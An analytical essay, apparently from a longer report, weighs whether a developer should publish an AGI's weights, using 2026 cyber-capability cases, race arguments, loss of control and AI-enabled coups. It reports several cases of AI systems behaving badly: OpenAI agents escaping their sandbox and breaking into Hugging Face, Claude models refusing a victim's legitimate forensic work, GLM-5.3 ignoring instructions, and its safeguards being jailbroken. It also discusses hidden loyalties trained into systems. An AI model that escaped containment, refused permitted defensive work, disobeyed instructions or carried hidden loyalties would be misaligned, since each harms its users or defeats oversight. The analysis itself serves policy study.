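A board that keeps its system closed while hospitals install fixes is counting on nobody else publishing a similar system in the meantime. In the model of waiting, *q* is the chance that a rival publishes first. This happened in 2026. Anthropic withheld a model with unusual hacking ability in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model that did almost as well on one of Anthropic's own tests.

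### Marginal risk

Withholding a system prevents little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method on this observation in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An assessor starts with a particular threat, such as fraudulent emails written to fool one person, and works out how serious it is and how well existing defences cope without the open model. The assessor then looks for evidence of what risk the model adds and asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on misuse had left out this comparison.

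How much a restriction achieves depends on what the assessor compares the model with. An open model that hacks no better than the best closed one may still greatly increase what a criminal can do, if the closed model's developer would have turned the criminal away. The fair comparison is with whatever the criminal could otherwise have used, including older open models and closed ones with filters that are easy to get round. OpenAI made roughly this comparison before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that an altered version of gpt-oss might be slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance on them, and this contributed to the decision to publish.

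Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. If every release raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, the harm more than doubles after 15 releases, even though each of the 15 developers can honestly report that it added almost nothing. A board could avoid this by comparing each new release with the models available on a fixed date, for instance two years ago, and counting everything that has become possible since.

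Marginal risk is least helpful to the developer of the first AGI, because no comparable system exists yet. A comparison with weaker models would show only that the new system adds a lot of risk, and the board would still have to estimate the whole harm. The second developer to publish has a much easier assessment to make, because its system adds little to the risk the first has already created. Each developer therefore has a reason to let another publish first and then follow immediately. A board might also be tempted to count a rival's expected release as if it had already happened, which makes the calculation easy but bases it on a guess about the rival.

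### How far behind open models are

The open-closed lag is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates it with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the index for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports the results of hacking tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran itself. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers both general ability and hacking.

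| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Some of the disagreement is probably measurement error. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the general index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. But the error range on Kimi's score is 148.4 to 159.3, so Kimi could be anywhere from behind GPT-5, which was more than eight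 months old, to ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi.

The measured lag also depends on the length of the task. AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, and GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on these. AISI also has models attack simulated networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It treats the result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. If open models fall further behind on long tasks, short tests will understate the lag for AGI, which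 OpenAI's Charter defines partly by autonomy.

Open models also look better on tests whose questions are public. Across 17 tests of various abilities, they were four to six months behind closed models in 2026 on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests or failed to remove the questions from the training data. But the private figure may be somewhat too high. Private testers often run open models on outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score.

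This evidence all concerns gaps that open models have already closed. The board of a company that has just built the world's most capable system wants to know how long the next gap will last, which can't be measured until open models catch up. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the sudden gains in hacking that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

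A lag in ability can also overstate an attacker's disadvantage, because open models are cheap to run. AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker who doesn't mind failed attempts can therefore run the open model about 45 times for the price of running the closed one once.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

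Estimates of the lag normally start from the day a closed model was released, although its developer had it earlier. Suppose a company uses a model in-house for three months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after the sale begins. The published lag is four months, but the company was seven months ahead. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* credits Epoch AI with the warning that closed developers hide part of the gap this way. Epoch AI's data include one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but it has no score on the index.

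A board deciding about a finished but unannounced AGI is at the start of those seven months, so it may have more time than the published figures suggest. But it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Z.AI, for example, had trained GLM-5.3 and was testing it before most people knew it existed.

The nearest rival may also be another closed developer. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within about two weeks of each other, made some of the largest gains in hacking it had measured. If a second company sells a similar system with weak safeguards, the first company's restriction protects people less, even if no open model is close.

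### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Instead, the company set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level, and meant the restriction to give defenders a head start.

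The cyber ability being restricted was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build a working attack from a known flaw, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. That trend suggested other models would reach its level in about November.

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios, the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. A rival that concentrates on one ability can catch up faster on that ability than it does in general. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the model's weights, about 320 billion, under the permissive MIT licence after a two-week delay for testing and early access.

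Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI had also promised a trusted-access programme that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. The programme could cover only Z.AI's own service, not downloaded copies.

How close GLM-5.3 came depends on the closed model it is compared with. By Z.AI's own figures, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks, while Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247, so the extra time helped Mythos 5 much more.

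Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and the older Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference this small could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models. This difference in safeguards matters less than it seems, because fine-tuning could have removed stronger refusals too.

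CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular, a security research firm, tested the model on 13 attacks, each with many dependent steps. It completed three at least once and refused none. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the attacks were not identical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That would make the lag about eight months.

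Irregular's tests also give a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate exercise, the firm planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen the original programs in training, and its memory of them contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It kept reproducing remembered code even when instructed not to. Closed models had also drawn on remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily inflate the scores of open models in particular, but a model that recognises a program may do worse on one it has never seen.

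The results conflict less than they first appear to. By the end of August, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks, but Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to better models. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 lower, six or seven months behind, which makes it comparable to the models of January or February, before anyone had announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that open models are dangerous, which favours companies that sell closed ones. *When guardrails go wrong*, a commentary in favour of open models, accuses those companies of stepping up their lobbying against open competitors just as the competitors catch up. But in reporting its result, Anthropic also made the awkward admission that a free model can nearly do what Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell, which a company concerned only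 with protecting its sales might have kept quiet. CAISI and Irregular agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model they have tested for hacking, so the general picture doesn't rest on Anthropic's word. Readers do have to take Anthropic's word for the comparison with Mythos Preview, because few outsiders could run that restricted model.

### What the head start achieved

The head start lasted less than five months, from the announcement to the release of open weights. Anthropic had competition for part of that time. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.5 from 23 April, and Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June. Both models were closed, so GLM-5.3 was the first model at about this level that attackers could run privately.

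By Anthropic's own count, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, but the count doesn't show how many repairs were installed. Had Anthropic published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders. So the restriction very probably prevented some harm, but nobody has published the share of those repairs that had reached users by the end of August, which would show how much harm it prevented.

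An invented example shows how that share affects the value of a seven-month lag over a four-month one. If defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 52% are left after four months and 32% after seven. For hospitals and factories that fix 3% a month, 89% are left after four months and 81% after seven. The extra three months help quick defenders a lot, but slow ones need money and staff much more than they need the time.

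The restriction did not stop the ability from spreading, and the evidence on what happened next is mixed. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took this as a reason to doubt calls for banning them. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described the wave as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise.

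Neither observation is strong evidence about whether open weights made things worse. An attacker who runs a model on rented chips leaves no record with the model's developer, so investigators may never learn which model was involved, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and detect a serious attack. A disclosure also does not mean that an attack took place. Many disclosures come from defenders who found a flaw before anyone used it, and a successful Glasswing would itself have produced a great many. Lambert thought the strain on emergency response teams looked like "the system working". Answering the question would take figures on actual break-ins before and after August.

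### Using the lead to prepare

If a restriction mostly gains months, its value depends on how people use them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this argument in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it reaches models that anyone can get. She argues that governments and companies should use this time to make society harder to hurt. In her view, trying to stop the spread altogether would become steadily less practical and require increasingly intrusive control over computing and research.

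Her argument rests on the falling cost of reaching a given level of ability, and Epoch AI's data give an idea of how fast it falls. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the general index. Kimi K2.5, an open model released less than six months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At that rate, a government trying to keep an ability scarce would have to control training runs a tenth the size after half a year, and still smaller ones after that.

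Similar arguments became common once open models were good at hacking. In June 2026, the month the US issued an export-control order on frontier models, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk at home. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to run teams of hacking agents privately, where no provider can watch them. AISI likewise treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

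The approach suits software better than biology. Four to seven months is far too short to build the main biological defences, so that preparation has to start well before any model has the dangerous abilities. A buffer also helps only if people know it has begun. Anthropic gave that notice when it announced Mythos Preview and warned that others would follow. If a company keeps an equally capable system secret, the same months pass without anyone preparing.

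Restricting a system can support adaptation, because it makes the system harder to copy and so helps create the buffer defenders need to adapt. A developer that accepts Toner's argument can therefore still restrict its system, provided it treats the restriction as temporary and first helps the defenders who are slowest to adapt.

### Whether an AGI's lead would grow

Toner's argument assumes that followers keep catching up. The contrary view is that a system able to do AI research would speed up its owner's work and leave everyone else behind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that the faster the final stage of progress is, the more likely one project is to finish it before any other begins. In that case a lead of a few months might become permanent, and a board that published its system just to keep pace with rivals would give up the lead and gain nothing.

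Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, and a system at the leader's present level doubles the speed of its owner's research. Over the next four months, the leader makes eight months' worth of ordinary progress and the follower makes four, so the gap in ability doubles. But the follower has now reached the level at which the leader sped up, so its own research doubles in speed too. It covers the same eight months' worth of progress in the next four months, and is still four months behind by the calendar.

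The same holds for any speed-up that depends only on how good a developer's system is, because the follower goes through the same stages four months later. The lag grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level. More chips would be one, since a company whose AI does the research could use them to run more of it at once. Secrecy would be another, if followers now depend on published methods and on the answers of public models. The leader might also use its system to hold its rivals back.

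A constant lag could be dangerous as well. If progress speeds up tenfold, society still gets four months to prepare for each new ability, but ten times as many arrive in that time. Hospitals that already struggle to keep up with a year's security updates would face several years' worth of new attacks in a year. A four-month lead would also be a much larger lead in ability than it is today, which matters to anyone worried about what the leader might do with it.

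The lag has not moved consistently in either direction so far. Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months, up slightly from the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Neither change looks like a leader pulling away, although the first sign of that would probably appear in models that a company uses internally but has not released.

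## Openness and the risk of losing control of the system

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people can't correct or stop it. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. A hospital or a student with good intentions could cause it, so a board can't prevent it by screening users for bad motives.

The nearest thing to an example of losing control comes from a closed laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents, which are copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. Because the company could still pause that work, this wasn't a full loss of control.

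Publishing the weights would make it harder to regain control of a system that spreads beyond its developer's machines. A closed system would first have to get its own weights out, whereas anyone, including an AI agent, can download open weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. A developer could switch off the copies it hosts, but if the weights were public, other people could keep starting new ones.

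### Alexander's argument of 2015

Alexander's essay, which reached Musk in January 2016, was about the danger of losing control of the system. Altman and Musk had been asked about Dr. Evil, but Alexander thought he was the wrong person to worry about, because it would be a victory if anybody at all had a usable level of control over the first superintelligence. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. His case against openness has three premises: progress from human ability to far beyond it may be very fast, a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, and openness lets the least careful builder get there first.

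Alexander called very fast progress a "hard takeoff". In his example, a system is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. His main evidence was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only a few tens of thousands of years. A small change in design might therefore greatly increase a system's ability, and a developer might achieve the same increase just by adding computing power. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't show how much computing power would be needed.

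The premise about safety has better support. Programs follow their instructions, which often differ from what the programmers meant, and programmers usually find the mistakes when the program goes wrong. Google, for example, can correct its maps after they direct a driver towards a cliff. Alexander feared that a system more capable than people might resist correction, in which case its developer would have to remove the mistakes beforehand. He also doubted that a weak system's good behaviour would last as it became stronger. Eleven years later, developers still haven't finished this work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

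Openness affects the risk of losing control because making a system safe takes time. In Alexander's example, if Dr. Good publishes a method for building a superintelligence while he is still testing it, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the system on. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join the careful side and give it a lead. Publication removes that lead, and the most careless person then determines how much time everyone has for safety work.

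### What remains if progress is gradual

Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly. The world would then have many systems of similar ability, and people could adjust them as they went along.

Two of his premises still hold in that case. A safe system takes longer to build than an unsafe one, and careless people will be the first to run whatever a developer publishes. But less harm follows, because a careless developer's system would be only slightly better than systems that other people control. Its failures would probably appear while they were still small enough to learn from. Developers can also learn more about the next model from tests on the current one if the next is only a little stronger.

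Alexander's essay also assumed that a published discovery would be enough to build the system. Sutskever accepted the essay's argument in his email to Musk, but added that the unscrupulous builder would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) made a similar point in reply to Alexander. Sutskever and Hibbard have both turned out to be right.

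Alexander now agrees. He explains in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan because they didn't yet know about "compute, training, or scaling" and pictured AI as algorithms that could leak. If that had been right, anyone with an open model could have become a leading laboratory, whereas people today can use such a model but "not improve upon it". He is neutral about open weights for now, although he doubts they can last. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if the closed ones are safe, people will have about that long to prepare for a dangerous open one.

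That is a big "if", since Alexander also says nobody currently knows how to align AI. His distinction between using a model and improving it is also much less reassuring for an AGI. A system that matches people at most intellectual work can do much of the work of an AI laboratory, so anyone who downloaded its weights and rented enough chips could use it to do AI research. They would still have far fewer chips than the leading developers. But Alexander's old objection, which is fairly weak for the open models of 2026, would regain much of its force for the system the board has to decide about.

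### How sharing affects the race

Nick Bostrom's argument applies if several developers finish at about the same time, even if progress is less sudden than in Alexander's hard takeoff. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he distinguishes the control problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold those systems to serve the common good. On the control problem, he gives most weight to how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals.

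If a leading developer shares its methods, its rivals don't have to discover them independently. Developers then differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay competitive and the gaps between them shrink. Sharing code presumably narrows the gaps further, because it also saves rivals the engineering work. Both kinds of sharing probably speed up AI development a little, which leaves less time to prepare. Safety research gains less from greater openness because safety researchers mostly publish their work already. Bostrom considers the effect on speed modest and the narrowing of the leader's lead much more important.

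Bostrom favours sharing safety work. A developer that publishes a way to control its system makes it easier for everyone to be cautious, and does little to make a rival's system more capable, provided the publication doesn't reveal much else.

To see why the margin matters, suppose a leader finishes a system but needs six more months to design, build and test the controls. Its nearest rival is eight months behind. Publishing the methods and code cuts that lead to two months, and publishing the safety work attracts enough outside help to finish the controls in four months. The six-month delay is Bostrom's example, and the other numbers are invented.

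| What the leader publishes | Rival has an equal system | Leader's controls are ready | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 September | 1 July | 2 months to spare |
| Safety work | 1 September | 1 May | 4 months to spare |
| Methods and code | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months short |
| Methods, code and safety work | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months short |
| The weights, on 1 January | 1 January | 1 July | 6 months short |

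A leader with time to spare can finish the controls and still be first. A leader whose lead is four months too short must either run the system without them or let its rival go ahead, and the rival faces the same choice. This creates a unilateralist's curse, because the chance that someone skips the controls grows with the number of rivals. If five rivals arrive early and each has a 20% chance of skipping them, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Sharing the safety work can't restore the lost lead, but it shortens the wait from four months to two for a rival willing to delay.

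Controls may also make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagines a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept that slowdown for a while and look for a better solution, but a leader in a close race would be overtaken.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early forum post, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that having a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however careful it was, and that OpenAI's published results would help create further competitors who might care less about safety.

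Bostrom also doubted the founders' hope that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Systems built from the same template may all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories reuse each other's code. Open weights make the problem even worse, since every copy of a published AGI starts out identical.

This argument is weakest in assuming that a closed developer has a lead to lose. In 2026 the leading companies were only weeks apart in hacking ability, so a board that keeps its system closed may still not have the six months in the example. Secrecy protects whatever lead exists and limits the number of people who could skip the controls, but it can't restore time already lost to competition.

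Anthropic, a leading developer, has nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical staff to such projects. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news.

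This is some evidence against the bleakest version of the race argument, in which no leader can slow down at all. But six weeks is only about a quarter of the delay in Bostrom's example, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects to recover part of the lost time. 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Bostrom would predict roughly this difference, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks neither period is long enough.

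### What outsiders can find

The same paper by Bostrom contains one of the better arguments for openness. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get constant feedback on what it can do. Outsiders have less motive to believe the system is safe, so their involvement might improve safety research more than it improves the systems' abilities.

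When Meta was publishing the weights of its best models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open systems should be "significantly safer" against unintentional harm, including a model copying itself, because many people can examine them. He pointed to the security record of open-source software. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 forum post, quotes his view and disagrees with it.

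Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software, because nobody can find a fault by reading weights the way a programmer reads code. Working out what weights do is a research problem in its own right, and that research requires access to them. Tse and colleagues note that some work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, needs direct access that a programming interface doesn't provide. With the weights, researchers can also attack a model using the same tools as real attackers, and repeat one another's experiments to check a developer's claims.

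A weaker open model is enough for much of this work. A researcher developing a way to detect deception can try it on Kimi K3 without waiting for an AGI. But a weaker model can't be used to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, and that behaviour may matter most for loss of control. Someone outside the company therefore needs to examine the strongest system, though this doesn't mean that everyone must have a copy.

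### Open models and closed laboratories

Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because, according to Tse and colleagues, there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add the risk if such evidence appears.

This is the right comparison, and it is true that nobody has documented a case. But we can't infer much from the lack of documented cases, because developers can't see what people do with published weights. The framework also lists, under accidents, the damage that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can do to safety training. Some of that training is meant to keep a system within the limits people set for it, so the framework does cover one route to loss of control, though it classifies it as an accident.

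Others think closed laboratories are the nearer danger. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors until nobody can contain them. danielms argues that current open models are not intelligent enough for this and can't work alone for long enough, and that the people who download them lack the computing power. The leading laboratories have better models and far more chips. danielms therefore wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, which wouldn't require a ban on open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models.

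The best evidence for this view comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

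According to *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both want AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, which would eventually reduce people to reading results and reports. That would leave less human oversight just as the systems became more capable.

People disagree about how soon this could become dangerous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical. A doubling of pace falls far short of Alexander's one-month leap, but it is faster than the slow progress under which he thought openness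 was safe.

danielms is probably right that closed laboratories are the more urgent problem in late 2026, although the claim that they are pulling further ahead is doubtful, since the measured lag of open models has hardly changed. But the argument is about current open models. If a board published a system that was already speeding up its own company's research, it would create the kind of open model that danielms says doesn't yet exist. Only a shortage of chips would then stand between the people who downloaded it and self-improvement. The argument is therefore a good reason to supervise closed laboratories more closely, and no reason to publish an AGI.

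*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, the forum post that quotes Zuckerberg, also answers the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for the laboratories. Several researchers expressed this view in 2024, expecting warning signs to appear first in the stronger closed models and give everyone else time to react. The post replies that laboratories might not report the signs, that researchers haven't agreed on what would count as one, and that other developers might keep publishing weights regardless. People heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, but the victim there was another company, and a laboratory could more easily conceal a failure confined to its own machines.

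The post's best point is that if thousands of people have a copy of an AGI, some will take no precautions at all. Nearly all research on keeping AI under control assumes that the operator takes at least basic precautions. Even a reckless laboratory has reasons to take them, since it has a business to protect.

### Scrutiny without publication

Two companies have begun to let outsiders examine them without publishing anything themselves. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,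 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside evaluators usually get much less access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it through a programming interface, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. During its 11 weeks inside the company, by contrast, METR saw performance data on unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

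A researcher who downloaded the weights of Anthropic's best model could have learned a great deal about its abilities and inner workings, but almost nothing about whether it was speeding up work on the next model. Inside access is therefore more useful than open weights for addressing the danger that worries danielms.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low.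 But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR's assessment had serious limits, however. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. METR was at least able to report the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

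Anthropic said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety reason under Bostrom's analysis, because such details could narrow the leader's lead over its rivals. But a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets would say the same, and readers can't tell which motive is behind the redactions. Readers of a redacted assessment have to trust the few people the company chose to give access, whereas anyone with the necessary chips can repeat an experiment on open weights.

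Outsiders can therefore scrutinize an AGI without its weights being published, but they would need more access than METR has had. Evaluators would have to run their own experiments on the strongest system, including its weights, while it stayed on the developer's machines. At least one other group would have to see the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supported the conclusions. OpenAI has given enough groups access to make that possible, but each has its own agreed scope, so they may not see the same evidence.

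## Concentration of power and the sharing of benefits

Evaluators who work inside a company can publish a warning, but the company still owns the system and decides how to use it. Many supporters of open release worry more about that ownership than about misuse or loss of control. They argue that sole control of AGI would bring enormous economic, political and military power, that no company or government can be trusted to use it for everyone's benefit, and that spreading the system widely would keep its owners in check. This is the strongest argument for broad availability, but it is more convincing about the danger than about whether publishing the weights would remove it.

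### How a few people could use AGI to take power

Even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry out policies, and either can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed after commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could make this kind of cooperation unnecessary, and they describe three ways it could happen:

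- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone.
- A developer trains a hidden loyalty into a system, which then goes to work in armies and ministries that know nothing about it.
- A few insiders keep the strongest abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves, and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup.

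Forethought, the research group that published the report, says the most likely plotters are the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It expects the danger to extend to established democracies.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and it would require more than AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass the top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. A plotter would also need robots, or control of weapons that already run on software. Economic power would probably come sooner, because a company with the only system able to do most office work could undercut competitors in one industry after another.

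The argument applies even when the people in control seem trustworthy. Brockman and Sutskever trusted Musk enough to found OpenAI with him, yet two years later they warned him that he could become a dictator. Governments don't have a reassuring record either. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. An AGI project could be just as secret and would involve far fewer workers who might object.

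### What publishing the weights would change

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is among the most prominent advocates of open weights. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter, published on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The signatories include Meta and Hugging Face. The letter concedes that release is irreversible, but warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

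Huang's favourite example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to Latent Space, a newsletter on AI. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, they first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. They finished the job with the open GLM-5.2. Anthropic presumably didn't mean to obstruct them, but its general rule determined what the victim of an attack could do in an emergency. A company with the only AGI would make such decisions for everyone.

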